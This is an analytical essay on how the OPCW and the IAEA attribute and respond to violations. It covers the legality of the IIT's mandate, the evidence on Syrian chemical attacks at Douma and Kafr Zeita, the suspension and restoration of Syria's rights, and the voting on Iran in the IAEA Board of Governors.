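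- Under Article VIII, paragraph 40, the secretariat reports doubts about compliance to the Council, and the decision sends those doubts back to the secretariat.
- Under Article VIII, paragraph 21(f), only the Conference may create subsidiary organs.

The first argument does not account for Part XI of the convention's Verification Annex, which governs investigations of alleged use. Paragraph 26 of that part requires inspectors to report any information that "might serve to identify the origin of any chemical weapons used". The drafters evidently did not want inspectors to ignore evidence about who was responsible.

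Supporters of the 2018 decision sometimes read too much into the annex paragraph. Knowing a weapon's origin does not establish who used it, because rebels can capture an army's shells. The paragraph also covers what inspectors come across in an investigation that a member state has formally requested, which is different from the work of a permanent team whose only job is to look for culprits. The decision tells the secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting information relevant to the weapons' "origin", presumably to draw on the annex's authority. Using that word helps justify the IIT, but it probably would not be enough by itself.

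The better legal basis is Article VIII, paragraph 37, which says the secretariat shall carry out functions "delegated to it by the Conference and the Executive Council". If the Conference must review compliance, it can presumably ask its staff to find out what happened. Orakhelashvili objects that delegation can't give the secretariat tasks the convention never foresaw, or upset the balance between the organs. This objection would be strong if the IIT decided whether states had complied, but the IIT reports to the Council, as paragraph 40 envisages, and the Council decides what to do. This also largely answers his point about subsidiary organs, since the IIT is a team within the secretariat that reports to the Director-General.

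In a 1962 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that UN organs could create peacekeeping forces, which the UN Charter does not mention, because such forces belonged to a kind of activity the Charter did authorize. Orakhelashvili thinks attribution fails this test. He concludes that members need not cooperate with the IIT and that its costs are not valid expenses of the OPCW. But if reviewing compliance covers the ban on using chemical weapons, identifying who used them looks like the same kind of activity.

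The demand for an amendment depends on the earlier claims, because the convention needs amending only if the OPCW lacks the power to name those responsible. Ecuador took a softer position than Russia and wanted consensus for any decision that might imply an amendment. Under Article XV, a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats a proposal, so Syria could have blocked an investigation of itself. This helps explain why Syria's supporters preferred an amendment, but it does not refute the legal argument, because governments sometimes make a treaty hard to change on purpose.

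No court has ruled on whether the decision is lawful. The convention allows the Conference or the Council to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes the request, but opponents of the decision have never had enough votes to do this. The decision is probably lawful. The most serious doubt is whether the Conference gave the secretariat too much discretion, as India also complained.

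### What the IIT may decide

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team may examine only incidents in Syria in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism did not issue a report. About 33 incidents met these conditions when the team began work in June 2019 with a core staff of eight.

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds", meaning that its information would lead an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that the individual or organization took part in using chemical weapons. The International Criminal Court's test for an arrest warrant is worded similarly, but the court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, so an IIT finding is closer to a well-supported accusation than to a verdict.

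When the first report came out in April 2020, Arias said the team was "not a judicial or quasi-judicial body". It can't hold individuals criminally responsible or make a final finding that a state has broken the convention. The secretariat passes its information to a UN body that prepares case files for prosecutors. Clingendael Spectator judged that this information could give prosecutors useful background but would not meet the standard of proof in a trial.

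In practice, it is hard to separate a finding of fact from a decision on non-compliance. Once the team reports that a member's air force dropped sarin, the Council has little left to decide except whether to believe the report. India's worry about the Director-General's influence has some merit, because an investigator who frames the facts can largely determine the judgment. But the Council can still reject a report, ask for more evidence or do nothing, and Syria faced consequences only after two further votes by governments.

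### Suspending Syria's rights and restoring them

The Executive Council held the first of those votes on 9 July 2020, three months after the IIT blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind those attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons it still had and correct its original declaration. According to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026), Syria did none of these things. Abdulghany heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documented abuses under Assad.

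Because Syria missed the deadline, the Conference could act under Article XII, paragraph 2, of the convention, which lets it restrict or suspend the rights of a state that ignores a request to correct a compliance problem. In April 2021 the Conference did so by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as the Oman Observer reported. No member had suffered this penalty before, according to Newsday (2026). The votes against had fallen from 24 in 2018. Some governments that disliked the new mandate may have been unwilling to defend a state that had ignored the Council's deadline.

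Syria lost the right to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the OPCW, Diplomat Magazine reported. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by all its obligations. This was a mild punishment for a sarin attack. Some opponents of the 2018 decision had predicted a "pyrrhic victory", because the gravest cases would only return to the deadlocked Security Council. They were right that the OPCW could not impose anything severe, but it did impose a penalty without the Security Council.

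The Conference would restore Syria's rights only after the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all the measures demanded in July 2020. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government accepted the IIT's mandate, opened sites and handed over documents. In October 2025 the Executive Council welcomed the end of "more than 11 years of obstruction", in the words of the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), and encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension.

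In November 2025, before Syria had met the original condition, the Conference authorized the Council to restore the rights after "taking into account any progress made", according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The Conference added that the decision set no precedent. On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar had submitted the draft, and 66 other members sponsored it, more than for any other draft in the OPCW's history, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency.

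At the end of June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues that the secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration were still open, so Syria had not met the original condition. Members relaxed it for a government they liked better, and it is hard to imagine them doing the same for Assad with 19 issues open. But the two governments also differed in their conduct. Assad's had shut the investigators out, while the new one was cooperating, which is what suspension is meant to achieve.

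Abdulghany points out that the decision neither recognized Syria's declaration as complete nor affected anyone's criminal responsibility. Nor did the members ask the secretariat to close the open issues so that Syria would pass. They changed the consequence without altering the technical record. Political influence of this kind is much less harmful than altering the record and keeping the consequence the same.

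### Russia's defeats in Executive Council elections

Russia has also been unable to win back its Executive Council seat since members voted it off in November 2023, although the Conference has never suspended its rights. The convention gives Eastern Europe five seats. A regional group can avoid a contested election by agreeing on exactly as many candidates as it has vacancies. *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, published by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, reports that the Eastern European group could not agree in 2025, so the whole membership voted.

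The results below come from the Polish government's *Poland in the OPCW Executive Council* (2023), TASS's *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council* and *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*, Krychkovska's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025), and the Ukrainian agency UNN.

| Election | Winners and their votes | Russia's votes |
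|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Poland (123), Lithuania, Ukraine | Fewest of four candidates |
| November 2024 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| November 2025 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | 51 |
| November 2026 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

Support for Russia has fallen slightly each year, but more states still vote for it than the 24 that opposed attribution in 2018. Some governments evidently think Russia belongs on the Council even though they did not vote with it on Syria.

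Russia has a respectable treaty argument for a seat. Article VIII says that one of the five Eastern European seats should "as a rule" go to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry, which Russia can claim to be. The reasoning was that countries with the most plants to inspect should help supervise the inspectors. But "as a rule" is not a guarantee, and the convention gives no country a permanent seat. Telyashev reported that after the latest defeat, Tarabrin complained of a precedent that would weigh on the regional group.

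Only some of the winners' reasons concerned chemical weapons. Estonia cited the Novichok poisonings of Sergei and Yulia Skripal and of Alexei Navalny, but also said that most of the regional group did not want to be represented by an aggressor against one of its members. *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, cited both the war on Ukraine and violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention doesn't deal with invasions, so to the extent that members voted against Russia because of the invasion, they shaped the Council for reasons outside the treaty, which is politicization even if one thinks Russia deserved it.

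Syria lost its right to stand for the Council only after an investigation, a 90-day deadline and a two-thirds vote. Russia has lost four Council elections, although the OPCW has never found it responsible for an attack. Russia can still vote in the Conference and stand again.

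## Whether the OPCW's findings on Syria were sound

Even if the OPCW has the authority to name the users of chemical weapons, it could name the wrong ones. Its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) has issued five reports on seven attacks, blaming the Syrian armed forces for six and Islamic State for the other.

| Report | Attack | Agent | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin on the 24th and 30th, chlorine on the 25th | Syrian air force |
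| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard, a blister agent | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces |

The Tiger Forces were an elite government unit to which the air force had assigned some of its helicopters.

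The Marea report, which blamed Islamic State, is weak evidence of the IIT's impartiality. The United States, Russia and Syria were all fighting the group, so a team biased toward Washington would have blamed it just as readily. A finding against a rebel group with Western or Turkish backing would be stronger evidence, but the IIT has never made one.

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) made six of its seven findings against the Syrian government, but this doesn't prove bias. By the IIT's account, all six attacks came from the air, and the rebels had no aircraft. Bias could also have entered earlier, when the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) decided which attacks to confirm, because the IIT can investigate only those. In October 2020 the FFM said it could not establish that chemical weapons were used in an alleged government attack on Saraqib in 2016 or an alleged rebel attack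 on Aleppo in 2018. The Saraqib conclusion would be unlikely if the FFM had been determined to incriminate Assad's government.

Earmarked funding gives more support to the complaint about selective scrutiny. By March 2026, 28 governments, most of them European or American allies, and the European Union had given or pledged 64 million euros to a trust fund for the OPCW's Syria missions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

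### The dispute over Douma

On the evening of 7 April 2018, as government forces were about to retake the Damascus suburb of Douma, dozens of people died in an apartment building. A yellow gas cylinder lay on its roof terrace, with one end over a hole in the concrete. Another lay on a bed in a building nearby. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached either building, so all three had a strong interest in what the inspectors would find.

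In its final report, in March 2019, the FFM found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It found no trace of nerve agent. The FFM could not assign blame, but how the cylinders arrived would largely settle who was responsible. If they had fallen from the air, the government's side had dropped them, and if someone had carried them in, the rebels were the obvious suspects.

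Two months later a group of British academics published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had examined the cylinders in Douma. He judged it more likely that someone had placed both by hand. Further leaks showed that Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped draft the FFM's interim report, had protested in June 2018 that a version edited by managers misrepresented the facts.

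#### The cylinders

Henderson argued that the roof cylinder had too little damage to have punched through reinforced concrete, and that the hole looked more like one made by a mortar or artillery shell. He also doubted that the cylinder on the bed could have come through the hole in the ceiling with its valve intact and its fins bent as they were.

The FFM consulted outside specialists in engineering and ballistics, who found the damage consistent with falling cylinders. It also considered whether an explosion made the hole in the roof, but rejected this because the expected pattern of fragments was missing. Henderson interpreted the marks on the walls differently. The IIT later commissioned its own experts, who also concluded that the cylinders had fallen from the air. Their conclusion answers Henderson's main objection, although someone who trusts his measurements could still ask for a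 point-by-point comparison of the calculations.

#### The chemistry

The FFM relied on chlorinated compounds in samples of wood and other materials from the buildings. Whelan objected that some were present at only a few parts per billion and could have come from household bleach or other ordinary sources. Low concentrations are weak evidence for either side, because chlorine disperses quickly and inspectors took their samples two weeks or more after the attack. But the FFM's final report did not give the concentrations, so outside chemists could not judge the objection. The IIT later reviewed the laboratory data and concluded that the source was chlorine gas.

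#### The symptoms

The critics' best point concerned the victims' symptoms. Videos showed bodies lying close together, some with foam at the mouth, whereas people who smell chlorine usually have time to get away. According to leaked minutes, toxicologists told members of the FFM in June 2018 that the symptoms did not fit chlorine. The FFM conceded in its final report that it could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical. Nobody had taken samples from the dead, and there were no autopsy records.

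The IIT's 2023 explanation was that the roof cylinder had emptied quickly into the building through the hole beneath it, and that very high concentrations of gas killed 43 people, whom it identified by name. Recalling the Douma investigation, OPCW (2026) noted that Syrians had learned to head for higher ground in a chemical attack because most such agents sink. In this building, doing so would have taken them towards the cylinder. The IIT's explanation is plausible, but without autopsies it remains a reconstruction.

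The IIT's attribution is probably right, because the alternative, that the attack was staged, leaves more unexplained. Henderson's assessment covered the cylinders and did not try to explain how dozens of people died. To stage the attack, someone would have had to kill them another way or bring in their bodies, then arrange the scene while the town was under bombardment. The IIT looked for evidence of staging, including by following up the Syrian government's suggestions, and found none.

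#### How the OPCW treated the dissenters

The OPCW handled the disagreement much less well than it handled the evidence. Whelan's protest had some effect. The edited draft had said that the cylinders probably released chlorine or a similar chemical, but the published interim report said only that laboratories had found chlorinated compounds. However, the final report mentioned neither the toxicologists' advice of June 2018 nor Henderson's assessment. In a formal inspection under the convention, Henderson could have attached his own observations, but the FFM worked under a separate arrangement with Syria, and its report included no dissent.

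After the leak, the OPCW commissioned an inquiry into who had broken its confidentiality rules, and in February 2020 it found that both Henderson and Whelan had. Fernando Arias, then the director-general, said that Henderson had played a minor supporting role, that Whelan had left before most of the work was done, and that neither could accept that the evidence did not support his views. Some of this is relevant, since Henderson had not seen all the material the FFM later gathered. But neither his rank nor an inquiry into leaks could determine whether his engineering was correct.

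The most serious allegation is about pressure from a member state. The journalist Jonathan Steele reported, based on one dissenter's account, that a senior OPCW official brought members of the drafting team into a room with three American officials on 4 July 2018. The Americans reportedly told them that the Syrian government had carried out a gas attack. If this happened, it was improper, whether or not the Americans were right. The pressure does not seem to have worked, at least at first, because the interim report published two days later was cautious.

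Other governments then needlessly made the OPCW's critics look more persecuted. In October 2020 Russia invited José Bustani, the director-general whom members had dismissed in 2002, to speak to the UN Security Council about Douma, and Western members led a vote to stop him. Letting him speak and answering him would have done them very little harm.

### How the IIT investigated Kafr Zeita

The January 2026 report on Kafr Zeita is useful for judging the IIT's methods because it contains detailed measurements and some evidence that does not help the IIT's case. The FFM had already found that someone used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon there.

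The IIT began its investigation in March 2024, more than seven years after the attack. It reviewed over 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, engaged nine outside experts and specialists, and obtained laboratory data on 13 samples. Twelve were new samples from the cylinder, which had been in OPCW custody since April 2017. Other people had held it for the six months before that. The FFM and the IIT relied on witnesses, and on photographs and videos taken the morning after, to show that it was the cylinder from the attack.

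#### The chemical tests

The laboratories tested whether the cylinder had held chlorine and whether the gas had escaped from the top:

- Rust: chlorine leaves chloride behind when it corrodes steel. The laboratories measured 2.9 milligrams of chloride per gram of rust inside the cylinder, 1.4 and 1.9 at the neck, and only 0.2 and 0.3 on the body.
- Paint: chlorine reacts with fatty acids in this type of paint to form a distinctive compound. Paint near the neck had 21 times as much of it as paint on the body.
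- Brass: the broken valve had turned red-brown because its surface had lost most of its zinc, leaving almost pure copper. In experiments, chlorine gas produced a similar color within 30 minutes. Bleach turned brass black-green, and hydrochloric acid browned it only slightly in a day.

The brass experiments are especially useful because they tested bleach, which critics had offered as an innocent explanation for the chemical findings at Douma. The paint test has a shorter track record, since the IIT commissioned the research behind it for this case, but two laboratories confirmed the compound.

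#### The staging hypothesis

The Assad government had long said that its opponents faked such attacks, so the IIT examined two ways of faking this one.

The IIT reasonably considered it highly unlikely that a hoaxer had brought an empty commercial cylinder and damaged it to look like a bomb. A ballistics expert found that the bulge at the cylinder's nose required an impact at about 120 metres per second, but the sides of the valley rise only 20 to 30 metres, and an object dropped from 30 metres lands at about 24. The FFM had found no explosive residue on the cylinder. A hoaxer would also have had to use several chemicals to reproduce the chemical traces, which were heaviest at the neck.

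Alternatively, somebody could have moved a cylinder from an earlier attack. This is harder to exclude because it would explain both the damage and the chemistry. The IIT relied mainly on the color of the cylinder's brass valve, which was still bright red-brown about 15 hours after the attack. A similar valve from the 2018 attack on Saraqib had visibly corroded within 14 days. But photographs of one other valve, taken two weeks apart, can't show exactly when the color fades, so they are much stronger evidence against a cylinder from months earlier than against one from the previous week. The IIT knew of no reported chlorine attack nearby in the relevant period.

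The IIT also pointed out that this was the first known chlorine cylinder in a metal cradle with three fins, a design that later became standard in attacks it attributed to the government. A hoaxer copying the government's weapons could not have copied a design it had not yet used. This argument assumes that the government carried out the later attacks. If the same people had staged all of them, they could have invented the design themselves, but they would have needed to keep up the hoax for years, in several towns, without anyone giving it away.

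#### From the cylinder to the helicopter

To identify the aircraft, an expert simulated more than 40,000 drops. A slow helicopter above 800 metres could have caused the damage, as could a fast one above 550 metres or an airplane flying unusually low and slowly. Twenty witnesses said they had seen or heard a helicopter. The improvised cradle also looked too weak to hang from an aircraft in flight, so the IIT concluded that a crew had pushed the cylinder out of the cargo bay of an Mi-8/17, a Russian-designed transport helicopter.

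The IIT then considered 13 airbases within range. Rebels held six of them, and Aleppo's airport was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17s at four of the remaining six. The IIT settled on Hama airbase, largely because of witness accounts, including those of at least five spotters who had been watching aircraft in the area.

This last part of the case is weaker than the chemistry. Hama's flight records, which the new Syrian government handed over in September 2025, show no Mi-8/17 taking off at the right time. The IIT's experts replied that the old government might well have left a chemical mission out of the records. That may be true, but it means the records could hardly have counted in the government's favor. The IIT also had recordings said to be of the pilot talking to flight control, but it could not authenticate them. Russia flew the same type of helicopter in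 Syria, and the IIT excluded Russia because no information pointed to a Russian crew. The IIT also could not establish who gave the order.

Some of the testimony does not fit the timeline. At least 14 witnesses described a dark yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but the IIT put sunset at 18:16 and the attack between 19:00 and 19:40, when the sun was well below the horizon. People often misremember such details years later, and a warning about the attack posted online at 19:17 supports the IIT's timing. Still, the discrepancy is a reason to give the physical evidence more weight than the recollections.

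The IIT applies the same standard, "reasonable grounds", to its whole conclusion, although the evidence is much better for some parts than for others. The cylinder very likely fell from the air and released chlorine. Since the rebels had no aircraft, the government's side very likely dropped it. Which airbase and unit were involved is less certain.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

The secretariat had long suspected that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete, and Assad's fall made it possible to check. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the secretariat had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in its chemical weapons programme.

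Syria's UN ambassador said that by June 2026 the new government had facilitated 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites near the northern coast and in central Syria, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Samples from buried barrels had already revealed two chemical warfare agents. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, put the number of munitions at more than 70 and said that searches had also found ingredients for sarin (The National, *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons*, 2026).

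Later discoveries included another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026). In November 2026, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

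#### What the discoveries prove

The dozens of munitions found at several sites, together with production equipment, prove that Assad's government concealed part of its arsenal. An honest official might overlook a few old shells, but not this much. Former weapons experts interviewed by inspectors also supported the conclusion that the government's declaration was incomplete.

A British diplomat told the Security Council that the May discovery showed "unequivocally" that Assad had lied about having no active program after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. Assad probably had lied, but hidden bombs show that the government kept them, not that anyone was still making more. The 42 bombs that Syria destroyed in August 2026 were unfilled and could have dated from before 2013.

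The discoveries give some support to the findings about sarin. The bombs included a type used at Ltamenah and Khan Sheikhoun in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that the rockets were of a type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. These discoveries make it much harder to argue that the government had no such weapons left, though a matching type does not show who fired a particular weapon.

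Inspectors also found hexamine, which Assad's forces used as a stabilizer in sarin. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights calls it a technical signature of the regime. Hexamine is also an ordinary industrial chemical, so finding it in a sample that contains sarin is stronger evidence than finding it in a warehouse.

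The 2026 munitions provide almost no evidence about the four chlorine attacks, including Douma, because chlorine comes in commercial cylinders that any water utility might own. Some physical evidence may also be gone. In January 2026, inspectors visiting sites around Aleppo learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from one site, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

#### The new government's interest

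Syria's new leaders are not neutral witnesses, because they came out of the armed opposition, which Assad and Russia had accused of staging attacks, and they wanted the OPCW to restore Syria's suspended rights. They also had opportunities to tamper with evidence. The OPCW reported in January 2026 that Syrian teams had visited four suspected sites before its inspectors did, and the secretariat had to ask the government to record anything that was moved.

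Syria's new government is unlikely to have planted the evidence. It would have had to fake munitions, warfare agents in decaying barrels and thousands of pages of records, and persuade former weapons experts to go along. It also gave the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team flight records from Hama that did not show the flight the team was looking for, which a government fabricating evidence against Assad would probably have added.

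Testimony from Douma is hard to assess because what witnesses said in both 2018 and 2024 suited whoever controlled the town. In April 2018 Russia brought residents and medical workers to The Hague, where they said there had been no chemical attack. In December 2024, after Assad had fled, three medical workers from Douma told Agence France-Presse that the security services had pressured them to give false testimony. The later account is more believable because it describes specific threats from a police state known for making them.

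Documents and interviews with former officials might settle more questions. The secretariat has asked Damascus for flight records, military logs and other information on attacks still under investigation, and it plans to report on 16 more alleged incidents. It may not get all the evidence it wants. When it asked to interview 23 people with links to the old program or relevant knowledge, Syria said 11 were available. Israel bombed some of the remaining stockpiles after Assad fell, and Katoub doubts that Syria's declaration will ever be completely accurate.

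Destroying the weapons quickly is also somewhat at odds with learning from them. In October 2025 the Executive Council approved faster destruction on site, which Russia's ambassador welcomed as a way to speed up the closure of the Syrian file, according to North Press' *TOPCW approves accelerated closure of Syrian chemical weapons file*. The secretariat is trying to make sure destruction plans preserve evidence of chemical weapons use. For Douma, testimony from the helicopter crews would probably be more useful than another simulation of a falling cylinder, especially if the crews say who gave the order.

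## Whether evidence or alliances decide votes on the IAEA Board

On Syria, governments argued over whether the OPCW inspectors' findings were correct. On Iran, they argue less about what IAEA inspectors found than about how the Board of Governors responded. The Board needs only a simple majority of those voting, so its membership matters a good deal.

### Who gets a seat

Ten of the Board's 13 designated seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The Statute divides the world into eight areas, and the other three seats go to the most advanced country in each area that has none of those ten.

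Twenty of the 22 elected seats have regional quotas: five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia, one for the Far East, and one for Southeast Asia and the Pacific. The other two move between regions of Africa and Asia.

Elected members serve two years and can't stand again immediately, but the outgoing Board can designate the same countries every year and mostly does. Mayhew found in the agency's archives that an American delegate spoke of "11 de facto permanent members" as early as 1969. The United States, Russia and China therefore vote on every case. Niger, which has opposed every resolution on Iran since it joined the Board in September 2025, will leave by late 2027.

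Geography alone does not determine which area a country belongs to, because each regional group decides whom to admit. Kazakhstan spent three decades trying to join one. In 2025 it announced that it would run against the Philippines for the Far East seat, and the Far East group admitted it after hard bargaining on the conference floor.

Israel is the most contentious of the countries still outside the regional groups. Arab governments refused to admit it to the Middle East group before a comprehensive peace, and one recent proposal would place it in the Western Europe group instead. In 1996, Morocco's ambassador pointed out that the African group had excluded South Africa under apartheid and welcomed it back afterwards, and he suggested that Israel follow that example with its neighbors.

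### What each bloc wanted from the Board

The complaint that the West controls the Board is nearly as old as the agency. In 1956 India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate it and produce "a colonial situation". In 1961 the Soviet Union objected to an "automatic voting majority" of the Western powers and their allies. It wanted to divide the seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, which would have left no bloc with a majority and given the neutrals the deciding vote.

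African and Middle Eastern governments mostly wanted more seats. In 1977 they pointed out that Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members but only 15 percent of the Board. The United States replied that technology and financial contributions should count as well as geography. Niger called it absurd that regions containing the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard. Western governments also argued that a bigger Board would be slower and less likely to agree. This was a fair point, but they had voted for a bigger Board in 1970, when the extra designated seats went largely to Western Europe.

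None of this concerned evidence about any country's nuclear program, but diplomats did think about future votes. Belgium said in 1985 that no reform could succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third", the share of seats a minority needs to stop decisions that require a two-thirds majority. The only easy change came in 1984, when the Board agreed without discussion to add a seat for China.

In 1999 the General Conference approved a 43-seat Board, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. The amendment is still not in force, because two-thirds of the agency's members must accept it. By 2025 only 68 of the 120 states needed had done so. Eight of those accepted it after 2017, about one a year, while the agency's growing membership has raised the threshold slightly faster. If this trend continues, the amendment will never take effect.

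It also needs a list that assigns every member to an area and is approved by 90 percent of those voting. The Arab states had sought a safeguard of this kind because of Israel. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said the mere existence of one would be too sensitive to touch, and others said there were several.

A smaller share of IAEA members sit on the Board than in the past. By Egypt's count, 23 of 60 members (38 percent) had seats in 1957. Today 35 of roughly 180 do (19 percent). Iran has used this decline to argue that the Board lacks legitimacy. But adding the eight proposed seats would not have changed the result of any recent vote on Iran. Even if eight more members had all voted no in November 2025, that month's resolution would still have passed by 19 to 11.

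### The votes on Iran

The table lists the main votes. The 2024 counts come from USIP publications, including *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024). For June 2025, the Azerbaijani news agency Trend reported the votes in favor and the abstentions. Later counts come from the Arms Control Association, the IAEA and the Associated Press's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. The secretariat's June 2026 findings are in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

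| Vote | For, against, abstaining | What the Board did | What the secretariat had reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22, 1, 12 | Found non-compliance but put off the referral | Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years and breached its duty to report it |
| February 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | Iran had removed seals to restart enrichment research and held a document on shaping uranium metal into hemispheres, a bomb component |
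| June 2024 | 20, 2, 12 | Demanded cooperation | Iran had not credibly explained uranium particles at two undeclared sites and had barred experienced inspectors |
| November 2024 | 19, 3, 12 | Ordered a comprehensive assessment | The particles were still unexplained, so the agency could not confirm that Iran's declarations were complete |
| June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Found non-compliance but put off the referral | Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at several sites |
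| November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Demanded access and an account of the uranium | Inspectors could not reach the bombed sites or check the enriched uranium |
| June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Recalled the finding and regretted that Iran had not remedied it | Inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power plant and could not verify the uranium stockpile |
| September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | Iran had given no information on its declared sites and no access to them since June |

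One member did not vote in September 2026 because it was behind on its dues. Venezuela, which had signed a joint statement with Iran in 2024, was excluded from the June vote, according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*.

Every vote in the table followed an unfavorable report from the secretariat. The Board has not alleged a violation that inspectors had not reported, and this is the best evidence that their findings matter. Unfavorable findings seem to be necessary for a resolution, but they don't determine when it comes or how many governments support it.

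#### Support and evidence have moved in different directions

Support on the IAEA Board for resolutions against Iran fell between 2022 and 2025, even as Iran accumulated more uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. In June 2022 the Board censured Iran by 30 votes to two, with three abstentions. Later resolutions received 26 votes in favor in November 2022 and 19 in both November 2024 and June 2025. In November 2024 the European sponsors said Iran had well over four times the amount of this uranium from which a bomb might be possible. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms, more than ten times that amount.

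The last comparison is a little unfair because the June 2025 resolution was much harsher. Nineteen votes for a finding of non-compliance may represent stronger support than 19 votes for a request for a report. The Board's elected members had also changed since 2022.

The three most recent votes are easier to compare because the Board had the same 35 members each time. The 11 members that the IAEA (2025) announced in September 2025 joined before the November vote, and membership did not change again until after the September 2026 referral. Support rose from 19 to 21 to 23 votes, and abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8.

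So at least four governments moved from abstaining to voting in favor. They could have been responding to the evidence, because by September inspectors had not seen the uranium for more than a year, or to the war that began in February 2026. Jordan and Saudi Arabia both had seats on the Board, and Iran was striking American targets in Jordan in the week of the referral. It is hard to tell which explanation is better because the Board votes behind closed doors and diplomats leaked only some of the names.

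#### Russia and China changed sides

Alliances explain Russia's and China's votes much better than the evidence does. Both voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, when it had barely begun enriching uranium. They supported further resolutions against Iran in November 2009, after it admitted building the underground plant at Fordow, and in 2011 and 2012. Since 2020 they have opposed every resolution against Iran, including those passed after it had accumulated enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for several bombs.

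Russia and China could say that the circumstances were different. The United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal while Iran was still keeping to it, which gave them reason to doubt that pressure on Tehran served any agreement. But American policy is no reason to think that Iran had explained the uranium particles. Over the same years, both countries' relations with the West deteriorated, particularly after Russia invaded Ukraine.

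The United States and its European allies have consistently voted against Iran, but this tells us very little about whether evidence or alliances decided their votes, because both the evidence and their interests favored voting that way. Of the 17 sponsors that the UK government listed for the September 2026 resolution, 12 belonged to NATO. Since abstentions don't count, the sponsors' votes alone could have passed it unless nearly every other member had voted no. The Soviet phrase "automatic voting majority" was therefore nearly accurate for this Board, though the majority depends on other governments choosing to abstain.

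Both sides lobby uncommitted governments. Iran International reported that Iran's foreign minister telephoned his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan before the November 2024 vote. Of the six, only Burkina Faso voted no. The Western sponsors said they had also talked widely with other members. Bargaining can also change a resolution's text. In 2006 Egypt voted for the referral after the sponsors accepted a line, aimed at Israel, about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

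The Board has voted on Iran about 14 times since 2005, and its membership changes every year, so statistics can't do much to separate the effect of evidence from that of alliances. Individual cases in which a government's motives are on record are more useful.

### India's vote in 2005

India is the clearest such case. In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to open nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal needed congressional approval. That September India voted to find Iran in non-compliance, although India had good relations with Tehran and most large developing countries abstained.

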